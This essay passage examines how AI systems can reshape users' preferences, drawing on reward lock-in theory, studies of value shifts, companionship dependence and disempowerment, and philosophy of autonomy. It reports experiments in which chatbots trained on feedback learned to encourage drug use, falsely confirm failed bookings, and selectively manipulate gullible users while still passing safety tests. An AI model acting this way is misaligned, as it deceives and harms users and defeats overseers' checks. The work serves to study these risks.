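Under initial reward, developers learn someone's preferences once and train the AI on those alone, so it gains nothing by changing that person into someone who would score it more generously. If they learn the original Bob's preferences, the AI leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when they learn his preferences, the AI's best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he recovers, to make him believe them again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because by then Bob may repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

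Reward lock-in can also stop people from acquiring a taste for something new. For example, a person and a robot share a kitchen in a cooking game where doing a task makes the person enjoy it more. At first, the person likes only delivering finished dishes. Then they wander across the kitchen and are about to pick up an onion, which would help the team's score but also make them start to like working with onions. A robot that maximises initial reward would do best to block their way. Similarly, a therapy chatbot might take a patient's unhealthy way of thinking as its standard and keep encouraging it, even if he would have come to question it himself.

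Maximizing initial reward can also mean changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant persuades him to become one, he will hate it, with a reward of −10 at every step. Judged by his original ambition, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there. It would make him miserable in order to serve a goal he no longer has.

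Reward lock-in concerns one person's interactions with one system, so it is much narrower than the lock-in of a whole world. Carroll and colleagues note that the two might overlap if people used such a system for long periods and it spread across society.

### Why short horizons do not solve the problem

The Bob example is made up, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about real-time reward. Their theorem applies when there are finitely many states, the effects of each action are certain, and one particular action permanently switches a person from one reward function to another. If the AI can get a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than under any policy that leaves the person unchanged, then every best policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

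This is because the system gives up a limited amount of reward to change someone, while the extra reward from the change keeps coming. Suppose changing someone loses the system 1,000 points and then earns it one extra point a day. The system will make the change if it maximizes reward over four years, but not if it maximizes reward over two. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts whenever the AI stops, but similar arithmetic applies to him. The theorem covers good changes as well as bad ones. For example, a tutor might put a pupil through a tedious month so that the pupil will enjoy algebra for years.

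Giving systems short horizons is an obvious remedy, and it sometimes works. Under real-time reward with a horizon of two steps, the best policy leaves Bob alone. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows.

Shortening an AI system's planning horizon removes the incentive for slow influence, but it may strengthen the incentive for influence that works fast and does damage later. For example, a sensational headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step will serve clickbait, because the disillusionment comes too late to affect its choice. A recommender with a longer horizon can take the lost trust into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

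Engineers may fail to make a system short-sighted even when they try. YouTube's 2016 recommender chose each video without planning the next one. But it chose the video that it predicted would lead to the most viewing over the whole session, which depends on what it recommends later. When engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the viewing that its own choices produced, its predictions come to include the effects of its future choices. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this retraining leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. Anecdotally, some people who build recommenders already know this.

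### What happened when researchers trained on user feedback

Training may not produce a strategy even if that strategy is optimal in theory. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user feedback would produce manipulative strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

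Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded support for the idea, the chatbot learned to encourage them and offered advice on how to do it. It also learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme. When a flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

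Most of this is flattery or lying, and the simulated drug user already wanted drugs. A fourth scenario, in which users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, comes closer to premise 1. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased how often users went ahead. But Williams and colleagues had set up the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and might then rate the rest of the conversation higher, a setup they call unrealistic.

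Their most troubling result comes from a version of the drug and theft conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions that came with the conversations hinted at who these users were, for example by implying that a user was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave those users harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice, even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

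Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the drug and theft conversations but improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking scenario, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was a small-scale attempt at preference shaping, because the chatbot couldn't get users their tickets but could still earn a good rating if they no longer wanted to go.

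When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The written reasoning showed very little open malice, though it may not reflect what produced the advice.

The experiments have limits that matter for premise 1. No real people took part, and the main conversations lasted one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no significant extra harm. The experiments therefore did not test the slow influence that the theorem describes. Harm did emerge in larger models of another family, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it was not limited to one small chatbot.

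Simulated users could bias the result in either direction. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares models' conversations with real people and with simulated users. In conversations with real people, sycophancy on each side tended to increase sycophancy on the other. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at its next turn. Simulations may therefore understate how far sycophancy can escalate in a long conversation with a real person. But the simulated users were also more sycophantic from the start, which might make them easier to win over.

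Other research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly dealt with sycophancy in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 11 models, which spared users' feelings and self-image more often than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of cases, the models agreed with whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The same study found that datasets of human preferences reward this behaviour. But it is not clear that sycophancy starts with RLHF. One team found it in models that had only learned to predict text, though a later attempt to reproduce this on OpenAI's models failed. If sycophancy comes from human writing, training on ratings may strengthen it rather than create it.

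Sycophancy can also be a by-product of training a model to be warm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. A company that trains a chatbot to be friendly because customers like it could therefore make it more likely to endorse customers' mistakes.

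Commercial pressure can also work against flattery. *Position* (2026) notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models overly flattering. But that flattery was obvious, and a company would find it much harder to notice a model that misbehaves with one user in fifty.

Companies still have good reasons to train on users' reactions. Williams and colleagues point out that thumbs-up ratings are free, that engagement is good for business, and that the ratings help tailor a chatbot to each user. This tailoring also makes manipulation easier. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a model with access to a user's history can learn what works on that user.

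Gârbacea wants chatbots to learn individual preferences, citing improvements of 15% to 30% on one benchmark, and proposes that they keep learning from signals that include engagement. Gârbacea lists psychological manipulation and value lock-in among the dangers, but considers them manageable if every personalised model follows the same safety rules. The 2% result is a reason to doubt this, because that model would have passed most checks that sample ordinary users.

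Premise 1 is only that training and commerce *can* reward a system for changing people. The theorem and the experiments are enough to support that, but it takes evidence about actual users to show how often this happens in products on the market and how much people change as a result.

### Limits on influence and what they cost

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious weakness in every one. The most cautious objective, which they call ParetoUD, allows the AI to follow a policy only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that cannot be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

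This rule protects Bob. His original self scores ten steps of inaction at 100, and he vetoes any act of influence because a single one would reduce that score to −10. But the rule also lets tired Diana veto her trainer's nudges, so the trainer can never get her to exercise. Similarly, a tutor could not give a bored child a love of geometry if the child would rather have no lessons. The rule also becomes stricter as AI systems become more capable, because each new way of changing someone adds another version of them with a veto. If an AI could turn the child into someone who loathes all study, that hypothetical person could veto the lessons too.

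*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system. That is a reasonable question, but a company with a product to sell is unlikely to adopt a rule that would so often keep the product from acting.

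Kanwal and Tran think it is neither possible nor desirable to stop AI from influencing preferences, and propose to limit the amount. Their "bounded influence" rule compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with their expected preferences under some baseline policy. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at step t, the policy must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

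where B is a total budget for influence and δ is a cap on the gap at any one step. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures someone's appetite for long articles, and under the baseline they would stay at 60. A recommender full of short videos lowers this by one point a week for ten weeks. The weekly gaps are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, which add up to 55. A budget of 50 would forbid this, and a budget of 60 would allow it. If the person then stays at 50, every further week adds another 10, so a lasting change eventually uses up any budget.

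The formula also has gaps. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so a system could move someone to the cap in a single step. The formula compares averages, so a system equally likely to make someone much more or much less religious could register as having no influence. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the budget and the cap for others to choose.

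One of the further rules requires that people not regret the outcome too much when they look back on it. But by then, the AI has already shaped them. The contented residents have no regrets, so this rule would not have protected their grandparents' way of life.

The hardest choice is the baseline. If the baseline is an AI that does nothing, a tutor who gives a child a lasting love of geometry will use up the budget just as the recommender does. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing path includes addiction or violence, because protecting the person's agency may require intervention. A company could exploit this flexibility by choosing a rival's product as the baseline, so that a recommender that shortened attention spans as fast as the rival's would count as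 having no influence.

The baseline also becomes harder to estimate as more people use AI. In the contented town, nobody can observe what the residents would have wanted without their assistants. Developers who wanted to enforce such a limit would have to collect that evidence while enough people still lived without the product.

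## How far today's AI changes people's values, attachments and choices

Premise 2 is that AI systems change what people want on a large scale. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on this, but nearly all of it covers minutes or weeks. Heavy use alone doesn't establish the premise, because someone may talk to a chatbot every day to satisfy wishes they already had. Researchers need to know what the same people would have wanted otherwise, and the best way to find out is to assign people at random to different AI systems and see whether the groups diverge. Surveys and chat records cover many more people, but it is hard to tell from them whether AI changed its users or attracted a certain kind of user.

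### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot changes which values people put first, even if the chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

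Everyone handled the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 people talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think, without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

The questionnaire describes people with various goals, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how similar each one is to them. Seven of the items concern personal interests such as achievement and independence, and ten concern social ones such as tradition, security and care for others. The main score was

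personal focus = average of the seven personal items − average of the ten social items

People who talked to ChatGPT moved 0.43 points further toward personal focus than people who only read. The difference was 0.38 points for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Dividing these shifts by the standard deviation of the starting scores, which measures how much people differed at the start, gives effect sizes (d) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.51 standard deviations takes someone from the middle of the group to ahead of nearly 70% of it. Researchers who set out to change people's values usually get effects of about that size.

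The shift had shrunk by the next dilemma, a few minutes later. The differences from the reading group were then between −0.06 and +0.08, indistinguishable from zero. About a third of this narrowing happened because the reading group's scores rose. With 50 people per group, the experiment was also too small to detect a slight remaining effect.

In the temporary shift, people rated personal success higher, but their ratings for care for others barely fell. The conversation took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time spent thinking may have caused some of the change. No group discussed the dilemma with a person, who might have had the same effect by asking the same questions.

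More worryingly, how much participants liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how much their values changed. A company that relied on user ratings to detect such influence would probably miss it.

Chatbots that argue for something can have longer effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments changed those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. In other experiments they cite, people who wrote with a biased AI assistant adopted its opinions, mostly without noticing, and warnings didn't help. Some lasting effects are welcome, as when long conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories.

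These experiments changed people's verdicts, opinions and beliefs, which are narrower than values. Someone can change their mind about one moral case and still care about the same things. The power to influence people also isn't unique to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence.

### Wanting a companion more and enjoying it less

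An AI companion could also make people want more of its company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this on 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding a pattern called a steering vector to its internal activity or subtracting it. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and came back a month later.

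Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but in addiction they can separate, as when a gambler craves a slot machine he no longer enjoys. The table compares people assigned to warm models with people assigned to cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
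| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell with all models, faster with warm ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose with all models, faster with warm ones |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | No clear effect a month after a single conversation |

The last row is the most direct evidence for premise 2. Researchers randomly assigned some people a warm model, and a month later those people wanted AI companionship more. The change took repeated conversations to produce and was small, about six points out of 100.

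The growing sadness is weaker evidence of dependence, because most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. People can be sorry that something is ending without depending on it. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate study where people had a single conversation, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

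Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%, while 13.8% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. That share is weak evidence of dependency by itself, because about a quarter of participants would have landed in each group if everyone's ratings had drifted up or down at random.

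The comparison between warm and cold models is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in the dependency group. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, it was one more for every 11, or about nine percentage points. If that held for a product with a hundred million users, about nine million more people would have this pattern, though four weeks of questionnaires can't show how many would develop a serious problem.

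After a month, a model's warmth had made little or no average difference to people's emotional health (the 95% confidence interval for warm versus cold models was −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations). Social health did not clearly differ either. Warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics, possibly because talking about politics was beneficial.

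The trial therefore found a weak form of the craving in the compulsive case, but not the misery. Attachment peaked with moderately warm models, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models were warmer, and the typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from neutral to the warmth at which attachment peaked.

Warm models also made people slightly more likely to believe that AI systems are really conscious, by about five points out of a hundred. This counts against the indifferent case, since people who think a machine can suffer are presumably harder to make indifferent to its suffering. But the assistants in that case steer conversation away from distressing subjects, and no version of the model in this trial was built to do that.

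### Time with chatbots, and loneliness

Another four-week trial, run by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, gives less reason to think that intimate conversation causes dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

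On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. These are the trial's most alarming results, but they are correlations, because participants chose how much extra time to spend. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. That adjustment doesn't account for events during the month, such as a breakup that makes someone both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

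The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. For the same amount of daily use, people with a voice chatbot became less dependent on it than people who typed, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. But the expressive voice led people to use the chatbot for longer, about six minutes a day compared with four for text. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm from that extra time.

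Conversations on personal topics reduced dependence slightly, by 0.06 points, compared with open-ended ones. In the British trial, emotional topics increased people's reliance on the AI by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with political ones. Both results can be true because the trials used different comparison topics and different measures, but they are a reason to doubt any simple rule about which conversations make people dependent.

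Average use was only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. Participants also started with little emotional dependence, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. We therefore can't infer much from either trial about heavy use, such as a teenager talking to an AI companion for five hours a night.

Surveys can reach people who chose to use AI companions in ordinary life. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of nearly 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. This is a correlation, so AI friends might make people lonely, lonely people might seek them out, or something else, such as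 moving to a new town, might cause both.

The survey gives little evidence that AI companions have already replaced human friends. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% were all among the 33% who used AI companions, at least 79% of those users also had such a friendship. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the survey, says that digital contact more often adds to real relationships than displaces them.

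Adults use AI in similar ways. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. Most of these users had turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than products designed for companionship. Exposure is already widespread, as premise 2 requires, but these figures don't show how much AI has changed anyone.

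### Judgment and choice in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people delegate to an AI outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, the four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not true to their own values, or acts against those values.

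Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values really are, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, Claude agrees that a user's relatives are spying on them, decides for the user whether a partner is a bad person, or writes every message in a courtship. Another Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe".

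Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%.

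Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophancy, and much less often by inventing facts. Users who suspected they were under surveillance got replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and their theories often grew more elaborate as the conversation went on. But these users usually already had the suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it. The records are therefore better evidence that a chatbot can strengthen an existing belief than that it can create a new one, and they don't show what the same people would have believed if they had used an internet forum instead.

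The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that seemed to go against their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample in which a user had actually made a value judgment that went against their own values. This outcome is the closest to preference shaping, but finding no cases is almost no evidence for or against premise 2, because the method could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A user whose values an assistant had thoroughly changed would see no problem to mention.

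User ratings can also miss harm. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average where users had adopted a false belief, but it was below average where they had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted. Users can mark an assistant down for harm they notice, but they may rate it highly when the harm escapes their attention.

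Training on such ratings could reinforce the behaviour, for the reasons given under premise 1. However, companies don't always train directly on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers. Choosing the answers this model scored highest didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. At least in this test, the training signal was less harmful than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it didn't protect users.

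In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise could mean that people were growing more dependent or that different people were giving ratings. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people rate a conversation to complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

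The measurements are rough. The model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that the model rated "moderate" and the human rated "severe" would count as a match. The data come from a single assistant, and the researchers could not track users across conversations.

A few of the conversations resemble the compulsive case. Some users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and some kept coming back after saying they meant to act independently. Among users with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter had no working support from other people. Claude may have been their last source of help, and taking it away might have made things worse.

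The contented case would be much harder to detect in this way. Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Their example of a loss that does not count is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The contented residents' inability to run the waterworks probably would not count either, although their inability to argue against a proposal might.

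### Whether small effects add up

The evidence supports a modest version of premise 2. AI systems can change what people want. In the clearest example, a month of using a warm chatbot made people want more AI companionship. No experiment has found that ordinary use causes large, lasting changes in people's deeper values, but none has run long enough, or with heavy enough use, to rule this out.

How long an effect lasts seems to depend partly on whether the chatbot was set up to produce it. The unintended shift toward personal focus faded within minutes, while moral judgments that a chatbot was set up to change stayed changed for two weeks. Training can give a system the equivalent of such a goal without anyone writing an instruction, so the experiments on ordinary assistants may understate the effects that a system trained heavily to bring users back could have.

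Repeated conversations can strengthen some effects and weaken others. The wish for AI companionship appeared after a month of conversations but not after a single conversation, while the warm models' appeal and their benefit to people's mood both declined. Extending any of these trends in a straight line would be a mistake. For example, sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, a rate that would take someone from 50 to the top of the scale in about six months, but most of that rise came in a single week.

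A change that mostly fades could still accumulate. If one conversation a week left a permanent shift of 0.01 points toward personal focus, the total after two years would be about one point, more than twice the largest shift that Rahman and colleagues measured right after a conversation. There is no evidence that this happens, but their experiment could not have detected a lasting shift as small as 0.01 points.

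A small push from AI could change a society's average values without any individual noticing, if it moved people in the same direction. Pushes in random directions would largely cancel out. In the experiment on values, chatbots from three companies all moved people the same way. Rahman and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the values commercial models tend to express, which are closest to those of rich Western countries. However, the only shared push measured so far disappeared before participants finished a half-hour session.

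These results do not lessen the doubts of Bengio and colleagues about a society-wide loss of autonomy. But a four-week trial that found no effect on health is also weak evidence about how an assistant affects a child who grows up with one.

### What a multi-year trial would need to measure

A longer trial could compare versions of the same assistant trained for different goals, such as frequent return visits or users' satisfaction a month later. Researchers could pay a third group to use no assistant. Assigning whole schools or towns to each version would help, because people pick up values from their friends, and a change that spreads through a group might not appear when only one member uses the product.

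Researchers would need to measure people's values several times, including after a few weeks' break from the assistant. A change that lasted through the break would be more than a passing effect of the last conversation. Researchers would also need to track how people's values change over the same years without AI.

Researchers need to measure wanting and liking separately, and questionnaires are not enough for either. They could offer people money to give up the assistant for a month and record the lowest sum they accept. It would be better to follow people who decide to cut down and see how many succeed. Repeated failure by people who sincerely want to stop would be much stronger evidence of compulsion than sadness at the end of an experiment.

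The trial could detect a loss of autonomy in contented people only by testing what they can do without help. Participants could plan a month, settle a disagreement or find the flaw in a persuasive proposal, then do similar tasks each year. They could also record at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would dread. If someone later changed in a way they had dreaded and was pleased about it, researchers would have a real example of the conflict between original Bob and influenced Bob.

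None of these studies measured whether people's concern for strangers, animals and possible digital minds declines over time, or whether people do less to help them. Assessing the indifferent case would require both measurements.

Such a trial would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 6,400 people in each. If 10% dropped out every year, only 59% would remain after five years, so researchers would have to recruit almost 11,000 per group, and more if they assigned whole towns rather than individuals to each group. Even then, a severe reaction that affects one person in a thousand would occur only about six times in a group of 6,400. Researchers would also have to recruit extra people who are isolated or already use AI heavily, because an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

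The assistants would also change during the trial. The model that Fang and colleagues tested in their 2025 paper is already several generations old. A five-year trial of one fixed model would produce precise results about an obsolete product, so researchers would do better to keep each group's training goal constant and let the underlying model improve.

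## Whether losing autonomy harms people who do not mind

Premise 3 is that losing autonomy is a serious harm, even to people who do not object. The contented case is its hardest test, because the residents enjoy their work and have good marriages and no complaints. Anyone who thinks the town has harmed them must show that they lack autonomy even though they live as they want to, and that this lack makes their lives worse.

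### Approving of a desire, and how the desire arose

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy often require both competence and authenticity. The residents lack some competence, since none can plan a month or argue against a proposal. It is harder to tell whether their motives are authentic, meaning their own.

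The philosopher Harry Frankfurt answered this question by looking at how a person's desires relate to each other. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of that craving is a second-order desire. Course notes from Pomona College on Frankfurt's 1971 paper describe three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wishes his craving did not move him to take the drug, but it does. The "wanton" addict never considers whether he wants to have the craving. The willing addict is delighted to have it. Frankfurt held that the willing addict's will is not free, because he would crave the drug even if he did not want to. But Frankfurt also held that this addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

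Unlike the compulsive residents, who are unwilling addicts, the contented residents are much like the willing addict. They say they would not want their grandparents' lives, and they voted to bury the network cable deeper after the storm cut it. If autonomy means acting on desires one endorses, the contented residents have it.

But anything that can shape a desire may be able to shape the endorsement too. Cyr's *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists* discusses a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about Beth, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer who trained himself out of pity. She wakes wanting to kill her neighbour George, approves of the desire on reflection, and kills him that afternoon. Frankfurt accepted that people like Beth are morally responsible. If someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, he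 wrote, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Cyr argues that Beth is responsible, but less so than Chuck, because she had no control over acquiring her character. But responsibility is different from autonomy. Beth may deserve some blame for George's death, but the psychologists still took away her own values, and Frankfurt's test can't detect this because she endorses her new desire.

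The philosopher John Christman therefore made a desire's history part of the test. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which are roughly these:

- The person did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to the process.
- This lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- The reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

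Suppose a resident lets her assistant choose her husband. A visitor shows her the full record of her upbringing, including every time the assistant praised her for leaving a decision to it, and she is not bothered. She meets Christman's first condition. But she never learned to argue against a proposal, which is a good reason to think her upbringing inhibited the reflection she would need to resist. Her contentment therefore fails Christman's test, although it passes Frankfurt's.

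The result depends on how the assistants raised her. They could have taught every child to argue and sent each one to live without an assistant for a year at eighteen. If most came back, the town might look just as contented to a visitor, but its residents would pass both tests. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, even allows that someone could autonomously want her choices to be formed by almost any process. The town's founders may have wanted their choices to be formed this way, but their grandchildren had no say in how their own were formed.

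Some philosophers set a stricter standard, under which nobody controlled by another is autonomous, even if they freely chose to be controlled. By that standard, people who are content under an AI's control are not autonomous. But a nun who thinks for ten years before vowing obedience would also give up her autonomy when she takes the vow, and many people would say that she was exercising it.

### Sour grapes and small mercies

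Philosophers were studying people satisfied with bad situations long before chatbots existed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, which forms when people stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing why. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

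The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48.5% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen thought that deprived people learn to expect little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so he did not conclude that the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not protest until a government programme taught them that they could expect better. They then began to demand water, electricity and a visiting health worker.

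These cases show that satisfaction doesn't prove a life is good, but they don't show that the contented residents have bad lives. A doctor could have examined the widows and found out what was wrong, whatever they said. The contented residents are well fed and healthy. They lack only autonomy, and its value to them is in dispute.

The women in Nussbaum's example changed their minds when they learned about an alternative, which suggests a way to test the residents' contentment. Residents could spend a few years learning to run their own lives, then choose whether to return to their assistants. Their earlier satisfaction would count for a great deal if they returned and for little if they refused. The nine days without a network were not a fair trial, because nobody had the skills to do anything except wait at home.

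### Pleasure, desire and lists of goods

Whether losing autonomy harms the residents depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard kinds of theory about this.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. They would therefore see no harm in the contented case unless the residents would have been even happier running their own lives. In John Stuart Mill's version of hedonism, some pleasures are better in quality than others, and the competent judges are people who have experienced both. The residents have never known the pleasure of deciding something difficult for themselves, so Mill could not accept their verdict and would have considered their grandparents better judges. It is doubtful, though, that Mill's view is still hedonism, since he seems to value something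 in these pleasures besides how pleasant they are.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The simplest version adds up a person's satisfied desires and subtracts the frustrated ones. Suppose a woman had 100 equally strong desires, including to write a history of her town and to raise her children in her own way, and satisfied 70 of them. Her score is 70 − 30 = 40. Her granddaughter's AI assistant has encouraged only desires that it can meet, so the granddaughter has 60 equally strong desires and satisfies them all, for a score of 60. By this count, the assistant has improved the granddaughter's life by limiting what she wants.

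Derek Parfit found that the simple theory has an even worse implication. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for more. The drug is free and will never run out, though going without it would be very painful. Every dose satisfies a strong desire, so the theory implies that you should get addicted.

One way desire theorists have tried to fix this is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. That helps with Parfit's drug because you had this desire before anyone offered you the drug. It helps less in the contented town, where the assistants have also influenced people's desires about their whole lives.

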